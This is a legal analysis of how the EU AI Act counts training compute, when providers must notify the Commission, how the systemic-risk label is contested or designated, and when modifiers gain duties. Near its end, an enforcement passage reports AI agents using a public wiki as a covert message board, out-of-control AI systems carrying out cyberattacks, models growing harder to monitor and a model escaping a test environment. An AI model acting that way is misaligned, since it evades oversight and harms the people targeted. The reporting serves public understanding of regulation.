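The European Commission's FAQ on the Act blurs this distinction. It tells providers to estimate, before a large pre-training run, whether they will use more than 10^23 operations "of cumulative compute". By that wording, the company in the example would exceed the threshold. This is probably loose wording, since the FAQ elsewhere refers readers to the annex for how to count. The company would have the better argument under Annex A.1, but it would be wise to ask the AI Office first.

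According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office published an FAQ page on general-purpose models in 2026, whose topics include how the compute threshold relates to systemic risk. The newsletter mentions no new method of counting training compute.

### What the cumulative count includes

Under recital 111 of the Act, the cumulative count covers work that a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, meaning training data that comes from a model or another program. From this, the European Commission draws a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Because techniques change quickly, it gives examples instead of a complete list and warns that the exclusions may change.

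| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training any weights that the developer merged, averaged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
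| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Training after release appears to count too. Recital 111 mentions only work before deployment, but in Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines the Commission tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

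The exclusion for research most benefits the largest developers, which run many trials before the final training run. In April the AI Office excluded these trials because they come before the large pre-training run. The July version excludes computation that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That is a better reason, since a competitor could get the same benefit by reading about those lessons in a published paper, without doing any of the computation. Erben and colleagues had recommended this exclusion on similar grounds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* starts from the opposite idea, that developers should count all the costs of a project. That would better measure what a model cost to develop, but it would also penalise a developer for every failed idea.

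The rule on existing weights disadvantages developers that combine models. If a company merges ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission would apparently count the total, 2 × 10^25, which is twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that merging brings diminishing returns. For models built from existing parameters, such as a mixture-of-experts model assembled from finished models, they recommend counting only the compute of the largest component, which here would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents that, but it also counts some computation that adds little.

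Its wording doesn't settle whether a base model shared by merged models should be counted once or once for each of them. For example, a developer might train a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, use another 10^24 to train each of two specialised versions, and then merge the two versions. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it is counted for each version. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which must be right, because the developer performed those operations only once. A developer could also keep several models separate and offer a service that sends each question to the best one. This creates no new weights, and each model keeps its own count.

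Excluding the recalculation of intermediate results can determine whether a model falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The backward pass of training uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Developers short of memory discard these results and recalculate them when needed, which can raise the work per token from 6P to 8P. The short formula ignores this repetition, but the hardware-based method includes it if U covers everything the chips did. A developer that measured 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with the hardware-based method, and had repeated the whole forward pass, could subtract a quarter and arrive at 9 × 10^24.

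The other exclusions are also harder to apply with the hardware-based method. If chips evaluate one version of a model while they train the next, their combined utilisation does not show how much computation went into each task. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques. The method also cannot measure work done on someone else's machines, such as generating text that a developer buys from another company. In April the AI Office expressly allowed reasonable estimates where a provider did not know how much computation had gone into synthetic data, or how many samples the supplier had discarded. The July text has no such passage, only the general margin of error and a duty to document assumptions.

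### Distillation and synthetic data

FIZ Karlsruhe had found it unclear how to count compute when a larger model (the parent) is distilled into a smaller one (the student). The European Commission settled this in Annex A.1. The student's total includes the compute used to generate examples for it with the parent, unless those examples are public, but excludes the compute used to train the parent. The FAQ repeats both rules.

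In a hypothetical case, a parent model has 400 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, twenty times the systemic-risk threshold. A student model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which the parent generated.

- Training the student takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing the 5 trillion tokens takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP.
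- The cumulative total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about three quarters of the threshold.

The student model stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even though it was trained on text from a model far above it. But if the parent model generated twice as much text and the developer kept only the better half, generating it would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the student's total would rise to 1.16 × 10^25, above the threshold. The Commission counts the rejected samples because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones.

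If the synthetic text is publicly accessible, only the 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for training the student counts. The Commission's reason is that synthetic data on the open internet may be impossible to distinguish from other data there. That justifies the exclusion for a developer that collected the data without knowing its origin, but the exclusion also covers a developer that generated the data itself and then published it, where the reason doesn't apply. The Commission also doesn't define "publicly accessible" or say whether a developer can lower its count by publishing the data after training. In this example, a company could reduce its counted compute by more than half by publishing the data.

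Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data. They argued that such data is much like any other dataset and that the number of discarded samples varies too much for a consistent count. But they noted that recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute that counts. The Commission's exception for public data looks like a compromise between the recital and what developers can realistically trace.

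There are good practical reasons to leave out the parent's training compute. A developer that learns from another company's model usually does not know how much compute that company used. There is also no sensible way to divide the parent's compute among its students, and counting it in full for each would put even a tiny student of a very large model above 10^25 FLOP. But the exclusion favours companies that can copy abilities from a stronger model over companies that have to build them from scratch.

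A developer that distils its own model must also work out whether the student is a new model, because the European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Section 2.2 of the guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On a broad reading, a small student is another version of its parent, and the parent's systemic-risk duties apply to it whatever its own compute. On a narrower reading, a student with its own large pre-training run is a new model, and its compute is counted separately. The exclusion in Annex A.1 fits the narrower reading better, since a provider would rarely need it for its own students if they shared the parent's status anyway. In its FAQ, the Commission says only that versions "descended from" the same pre-training run by the same provider are one model, which leaves open whether learning from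 a model's outputs counts as descent.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason through problems step by step. The European Commission clearly counts the compute used for the adjustments as training compute, but it does not say whether the compute used to produce the attempts also counts.

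The compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning very probably counts toward the systemic-risk threshold. The attempts contribute to the model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test, and they are also samples that a model generated for its own training, much like private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues, who otherwise wanted to exclude synthetic data, would count the attempts because they depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training a different model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

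Sampling can also take more compute than training for language models, though the difference is less extreme. For a model with P parameters, producing a token takes about 2P operations and training on it takes 6P. If the developer trains on every attempt, sampling adds a third to the compute used for training. If it keeps one attempt in ten, the proportion in the Commission's synthetic-data example, sampling takes 20P operations for every 6P used for training.

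Counting the computation used to sample attempts in reinforcement learning could decide whether a model meets the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for the updates in reinforcement learning has a total of 7 × 10^24. If only one in ten sampled attempts is used for updates, sampling adds 3.3 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Running a reward model to score the attempts would add more. The Commission excludes the computation used to train reward models but not the computation used to run them, so the latter seems to count under the general rule.

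I doubt the Commission would exclude attempts from which the model learned nothing, though some developers may argue that these are failed experiments, which it does exclude. That exclusion is for work that helps only by teaching people something, while discarded attempts are a routine part of a successful training process.

It is less clear whether sampling during reinforcement learning counts toward the 10^23 threshold. Only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, and one can describe sampling either as part of each update or as a step before it. Few developers will need to settle this, because most models with a large reinforcement-learning stage exceed 10^23 in pre-training alone.

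A few years ago, how these later stages were counted would have made little difference at either threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They calculate that a later method, which trained a model of the same size on pairs of better and worse answers, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a negligible amount. But they report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. As that share grows, more developers' status will depend on how the later stages are counted, and the Commission has not written a rule for this.

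### The margin of error

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Actual compute could exceed the 10^25 threshold whenever the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24. Similarly, a provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, may have used only 8.4 × 10^24.

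The consultation paper had no overall margin. The AI Office proposed only that approximations were valid if they changed the final result by less than 5%. That rule covered shortcuts in the calculation, not uncertainty about the inputs, so the 30% margin in the July rule is not simply a looser version of it. The July rule is more realistic, though. The short formula was about 6% too low for Llama 3.1 405B, so it would have broken the 5% rule if the AI Office had not approved the formula separately. Developers also have to estimate compute before training ends, when they cannot know exactly how well their chips will perform or how much fine-tuning they will do.

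Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is even more than 30%. At that ratio, a developer could get 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP from the architecture-based formula and 1.12 × 10^25 from its chip logs, one on each side of the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean, about 9.5 × 10^24 here. (In the annex to their study, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, which is slightly lower.) The Commission lets providers choose one method, so a developer with conflicting results has an incentive to choose the one that gives the lower figure.

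The Act's threshold remains 10^25 FLOP despite the 30% margin, rather than rising to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that learns its true figure is above 10^25 cannot rely on an earlier, lower estimate. The wording is weaker when a provider is already fairly sure of its figure. A company that believes it used 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8.0 × 10^24 and correctly say that its belief is within 30% of the reported number. The Commission presumably expects the provider's best estimate rather than the lowest defensible one, but it does not say so. It does require a record of the method, assumptions and uncertainty, and the company would have to explain there why it chose a figure it did not believe.

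## Notifying the Commission, contesting the label, and designation

The Commission relies on developers to count their own training compute and to report when a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act (consolidated text) sets the deadline for that report, lets a developer argue that its model should not carry the systemic-risk label, and allows the Commission to apply the label on its own initiative. Section 2.3 of the Commission's guidelines gives the details.

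### From estimate to notification

In Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission expects a company to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. A company planning a large language model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would reach a total of 9 × 10^24, so it would have nothing to notify. It would still have to monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

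Being near the threshold has no other legal consequence, and a developer just below 10^25 does not have to warn the Commission. The Commission asks every provider whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor its compute, although a company at 10^24 has little need to. A company at 9 × 10^24 should be more careful, because with the 30% margin of error its true total could be about 1.2 × 10^25.

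Halfway through pre-training, the company decides to do much more reinforcement learning, which adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the expected total to 1.2 × 10^25. Article 52(1) now requires it to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The two weeks therefore run from the decision, even if training will not cross the threshold for months. The Commission relies here on recital 112, which notes that developers plan training and allocate compute in advance, and so can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

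It is less clear how sure the company has to be. The Act requires notification once it "becomes known" that the requirement "will be met". The European Commission's guidelines set a lower standard, under which a notification may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. In its FAQ, the Commission returns to a standard of knowledge and refers to providers who "know they are developing one of the most advanced models". A company with a firm budget for the extra training satisfies all three. One that will decide on that training after seeing the first results could argue that it doesn't know yet, but that would go against the guidelines, and notifying early takes little more than a letter.

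The notification can be short. The provider gives its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information. Because of the rounding, the provider of a model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself. The Commission does not ask at this stage what the model can do, unless the provider wants to contest the label.

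In April the AI Office had proposed that developers estimate only their pre-training compute before the run, because pre-training still made up "the vast majority" of the total and developers might not yet know how much they would use afterwards. They would then have had to monitor the cumulative figure and notify the Commission if it was going to pass the threshold. If the company in the example had planned its full 1.2 × 10^25 from the beginning, its first estimate under the April proposal would have been 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, and it could have begun training without notifying the Commission. Under the July rule, it would have to count all the training compute it planned to use and notify at once.

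On 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that pre-training run would take about 20 days, so the change might bring the notification forward by only a few weeks. The change matters more for developers that put much of their compute into later stages, since their pre-training estimate may never reach 10^25. They also have more to do under the July rule, because they must forecast the part of the work that is hardest to plan.

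The Commission has also narrowed the duty to notify. Article 52(1) covers any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. In two footnotes to Section 2.3.2, the Commission states that a company currently has to notify it only after passing 10^25 FLOP or modifying another company's high-impact model on a large enough scale. A company that uses 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce a model by distillation therefore does not have to notify the Commission, even if the model matches the best in the world.

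That company might still have the heavier duties. In Section 2.3.1 the Commission writes that a model falls into the systemic-risk class from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. On a strict reading, the developer of the distilled model would have to comply with Article 55 without having to tell anyone that it applies, so in practice the Commission would have to find the model on its own.

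### Contesting the label

If the company expects its model to be mediocre despite its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Article 52(2) allows it to submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company. Under Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines, its arguments must be well substantiated and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt is not enough.

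The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since a model without them cannot pose systemic risk. The European Commission wants the provider to submit any information it has on the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast those results with a scaling analysis, usually by training several small versions, measuring how their scores improve with compute, and extrapolating to the planned size. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, the expected tool use and the length of text the model can handle.

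The Commission's timing will often make a provider's evidence weak. It wants to be notified before pre-training, and providers submit their arguments against the label with the notification, so a provider that notifies on time has to rely on forecasts of its model's performance. It also has a motive to forecast low scores. A provider whose model crosses the threshold only later, through extra fine-tuning, can submit real test results.

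The Commission has some protection against that. If it accepts the arguments, its decision will require the provider to notify it again when the facts change substantially, or when the provider learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, the provider would have to notify again if its model did much better than it had forecast. The Commission can then reject the arguments it had accepted.

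In this assessment, the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold, along with its benchmark scores and anything else that affects its capabilities. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of successfully contesting the label than one whose model used 10^26.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. In Section 2.3.3, the European Commission says that providers cannot base this argument on safety measures, whether in place or planned, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Its reason is that a model with such measures still poses risks, which someone must keep assessing and mitigating.

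Excluding mitigations seems right to me, because if good safeguards removed the label, they would also remove the duty to maintain them, and the most careful developers would be the first to escape supervision. The provider can still use the same safeguards to meet its duties under Article 55. But with mitigations excluded, it is hard to see how the second argument could succeed, and the Commission gives no example. Perhaps it could succeed for a very capable model that only a few hospitals can use, since a systemic risk has to be able to spread at scale.

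The line between a safeguard and a missing capability may also cause disputes. A developer might remove virology texts from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. This is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists "data curation" among the evidence that bears on capabilities. It is therefore likely that this developer could cite the model's poor virology results, while one that trained its model to refuse virology questions could not. The first developer would still have to show that its model falls short of the most advanced models more generally.

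The label stays in place during the review. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, including during the review. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider hears of the decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and allow it to respond. The provider also has access to the case file.

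Neither Article 52 nor Section 2.3.3 sets a deadline for the decision. If a challenge suspended the duties, every provider would have a reason to file one and hope for a slow reply. Because the duties continue during the review, providers whose challenges succeed will already have paid for testing, security and incident reporting. A large developer that already has staff for this work will hardly notice, but for a small company with one model just over 10^25, the expense could make contesting not worthwhile.

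### Models that fall behind the frontier

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission concludes in Section 2.3.3 that this standard will change and does not refer "to a fixed level of capabilities". A developer can therefore successfully contest the label for a model that would have kept it a few years earlier, although the 10^25 compute threshold is the same.

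If the leading developers train their models with 10^27 FLOP in 2028, a company that trains one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP will still be over the threshold and have to notify the Commission. But its model may resemble the leading models of several years earlier, and its benchmark scores would then give it a strong case against the systemic-risk label. The Commission could exempt a whole generation of models from the heavier duties by accepting such cases one at a time, without adopting the delegated act it would need to change the threshold. Each provider would still have to notify, assemble the evidence and comply with those duties until it received a decision.

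A serious objection to a moving standard is that a model able to help someone break into a hospital's computers keeps that ability when a better model appears. If it was dangerous enough to supervise in 2026, it may still be in 2028. Defences may have improved by then, or attackers may prefer the newer model, but neither is certain. The Commission says the standard will change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", which leaves it room to keep older models in the class if the danger remains. The Act's definition makes that harder because it mentions only how a model compares with others.

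The moving standard also helps new models more than old ones. The Commission looks at whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A provider that notified in August 2025, when its model was close to the best, has no stated procedure for raising the matter again in 2028. The right to request reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The Commission might consider a late request, since nothing in Article 52 forbids that, but the provider could not require it to.

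Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 may have an advantage that I doubt anyone intended. Their later deadline of 2 August 2027 appears to cover notification as well. A provider that first notifies in the summer of 2027 could ask the Commission to compare its model, by then at least two years old, with that year's leading models.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also apply the label itself, by designating a model on either of two grounds. The first is that the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't. The heavier duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify. The second is that the model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of high-impact models, whatever its training compute. In that case the provider has done nothing wrong, and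 the duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

*Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition, describes the second kind of designation as a complement to the threshold and calls for an "overall assessment" of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first three, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the legal text, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute, which the Commission may also estimate from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. These three criteria would mostly identify models already near the threshold.

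The other four, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, go further. They cover:

- the model's inputs and outputs, compared with the state of the art for each type;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

In an FAQ on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions), the European Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. This matters to the developer of a small model that works well as an agent, and to the developer of the distilled model at 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the notification rules don't cover. To bring that distilled model under supervision, the Commission would designate it, and the model's benchmark results would be the obvious evidence.

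The criterion on reach is the only one with a number. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission still has to weigh this presumption against the other criteria, so a weak model with 10,000 business users does not get the label automatically.

The wording seems to make the presumption easier to trigger for some ways of distributing a model than for others. "Made available" is broader than "used", so a model that a cloud company offers to all its business customers could pass 10,000 on the first day, even if few of them try it. A developer that posts its model's parameters online for download may have no registered users at all, however many companies run the model. In that case, the Commission could rely on other criteria but not on the presumption.

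Reach could also matter for older models. A model that no longer matches the most capable ones may still be part of thousands of products, and the Act allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities. The Commission states in Section 2.3.3 that accepting a provider's arguments does not prevent it from designating the same model later. If a model is very popular, the Commission could therefore still designate it for its impact, even after the developer shows that it is behind the frontier.

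The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. According to Recital 113, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring by drawing its attention to models that may need the systemic-risk label. The panel cannot designate a model itself, and the Commission does not have to follow an alert. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. The panel should be most useful for models below 10^25 FLOP, whose developers have no duty to notify the Commission.

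A provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Under Article 52(5), the Commission has to take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess the model. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

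New and more powerful models from competitors would be an obvious reason to give. Oddly, a provider whose model the Commission designated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can cite these models twice a year, while a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that lost its argument at notification has no such right.

### What has happened since August 2025

The European Commission has been able to rule on providers' arguments and designate models since 2 August 2025. Under section 5.3 of the guidelines, providers that had already trained a systemic-risk model for later release, or were training or planning one, had two weeks from that date, until 16 August 2025, to notify the Commission.

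In April, the AI Office promised special consideration to companies that had never released such a model, and linked it to the deadlines it would set for their other duties. The July version keeps the promise but makes it vaguer. It no longer mentions deadlines and refers only to allowing "a timely placing on the market".

In its FAQ, the European Commission describes the first year in general terms. It says that the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and mitigating risks, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Because the FAQ does not separate notifications from other information, it does not show how many models providers have notified. It also does not show whether any provider has successfully contested the label.

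Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date. The Act sets no date for the first version, and its exception for trade secrets and confidential business information could be broad. Since developers notify the Commission before pre-training, it will learn of models they have not announced, and it could hardly list those without revealing a company's plans. For a model already on sale, the label itself seems unlikely to reveal a secret.

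The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It was widely expected to begin with problems common to many providers, and *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) named safety and security as priorities. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Two days later, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received questions about security. She did not name them, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

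Virkkunen asked how developers would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

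Attention then shifted to incidents at the largest developers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission confirmed to Reuters in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Cornelißen also quotes AFP's report of a press briefing on 11 September, where the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but he did not announce a recall.

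dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems that had got out of control carried out several cyberattacks. By late November it had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the questions concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

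These cases have raised a legal problem that also affects notification. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the developer of a model still in testing can argue that Chapter V does not apply yet.

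The argument has some support in the text, but I think the Commission has the better case for systemic-risk models. Recital 97, which the AI Office quoted in the consultation paper, exempts some purely internal uses of a model but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Article 52 also requires a notification before training is complete, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Still, a duty to announce a model in advance is much narrower than liability for what it does in a laboratory. If the escaped model was a later version of one already on the market, the problem may not arise, because the Commission treats both as the same model.

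The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose status does not appear to be in dispute. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not notify the Commission would be a harder test of the system. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain similarly argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

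The AI Office can learn of an undeclared model in several ways. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An engineer who has seen the chip logs could use the whistleblower tool to give the Office far more information than an outside estimate would. The Office can also formally request compute figures from the developer.

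The Commission needs staff to check the answers, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, and Pour Demain is not a neutral source, since it also signed the open letter. But a unit of 36 busy with incidents at the largest companies will have little time to recalculate the compute of a developer that says it stopped just short of the threshold.

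## When altering another company's model brings duties

Many companies that sell AI models do not train them from scratch. A software firm might download an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tune it on court judgments and sell the result to law offices under its own name. The firm could then be a provider under the Act, even though another company did nearly all the training and the firm may know little about how it was done.

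The Act does not settle whether the original developer or the company that altered the model is responsible for the altered version. Recital 97 says only that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission called responsibility for altered models "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications" in an earlier text quoted by the trade outlet PYMNTS.

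In Section 3.2 of its guidelines, the European Commission draws on EU product law to decide when altering a model brings duties. According to the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, a product may count as new after important changes that aim "to modify its original performance, purpose or type". By analogy, a company that alters someone else's model (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the altered model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

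A small firm would struggle to say whether a change is significant, so the April and July texts both measure significance by training compute. This excludes many kinds of adaptation. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank the methods from light to heavy: writing better prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of the output, having the model consult company documents, fine-tuning, and distillation. The first three involve no training, so their training compute is zero however much they change what customers see.

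### From fixed lines to a fraction

In April the AI Office proposed fixed compute thresholds for modifications, each a third of an existing threshold. A company that used more than about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would be presumed to become a provider with the basic duties. If the original model carried systemic risk, a company that used more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it would also take on the heavier duties. If the original did not carry systemic risk, the heavier duties would still apply if the combined compute of the original and the modification passed 10^25 FLOP and the company knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

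In July the European Commission replaced this with one indicative criterion. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Each token of further training takes 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP, so the software firm would have crossed the April threshold after about 70 billion tokens. One machine with eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation could do that in twelve days. The July threshold for the same model is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or five trillion tokens, which would take the same machine 2.4 years. The AI Office had expected few modifications to meet even the April threshold, which seems optimistic given how little computing that requires.

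The table applies both versions to models of three sizes. The largest figure is the estimate by Erben and colleagues for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Original (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | April proposal | July criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^22 | Basic duties | No duties (1.4%) |
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | Basic duties | Basic duties (42%) |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties (22%) |
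| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^23 | Basic duties | No duties (0.3%) |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | No duties (13%) |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties (39%) |

The AI Office meant a fixed threshold, as shown by the figure of 3 × 10^21 next to its phrase "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model". The phrase alone could be read as a third of the original model's compute. Orrick describes the threshold that way in both texts and so misses how much changed between them.

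The Commission chose a fraction to treat large and small models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a model with more parameters. Under the April line, a company could therefore have trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens before becoming a provider, but Llama 3.1 405B on only 1.4 billion. With a fraction, the number of parameters cancels out if the company trains the whole model, so it becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

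The result therefore depends on how much data the original model was trained on. Suppose two models each have 8 billion parameters, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A company that trains each on another 1.2 trillion tokens becomes the provider of the first (40% of the original compute) but not of the second (8%), although it did the same work on both. Perhaps a model trained on more text is harder to change, but the Commission justifies the fraction only by the number of parameters.

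It also calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects that more modifiers may meet it as they use more compute. Slaughter and May, a law firm, repeats that expectation. The expectation would follow if the threshold were a fixed amount of compute. Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, the number of modifiers above it will rise only if the compute used for modifications grows faster than the compute used for original training runs.

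### When the original's compute is unknown

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. For an open model with a published token count, it can estimate the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. For a closed model, it may have no basis for an estimate. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German lobby register, pointed out that under the draft code of practice providers would disclose the figure only to the authorities.

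If a modifier neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. These are normally the lowest values the one-third rule could produce, since most models in each class were trained with more compute than the minimum for that class. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold is about a seventh of the one that would apply if the modifier knew the training compute. A developer that doesn't disclose this figure can therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise not have.

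### Passing 10^25 in someone else's hands

The added-compute test from April was dropped in July without a replacement, which matters most for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and does not have to notify the Commission. Another company, acting independently, then trains the model further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The altered model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to train the inherited weights counts towards the cumulative figure. Under the April test, that total would have given the second company the heavier duties. Under the July criterion, the second company is not a provider at all, because its modification used only 22% of the original model's training compute.

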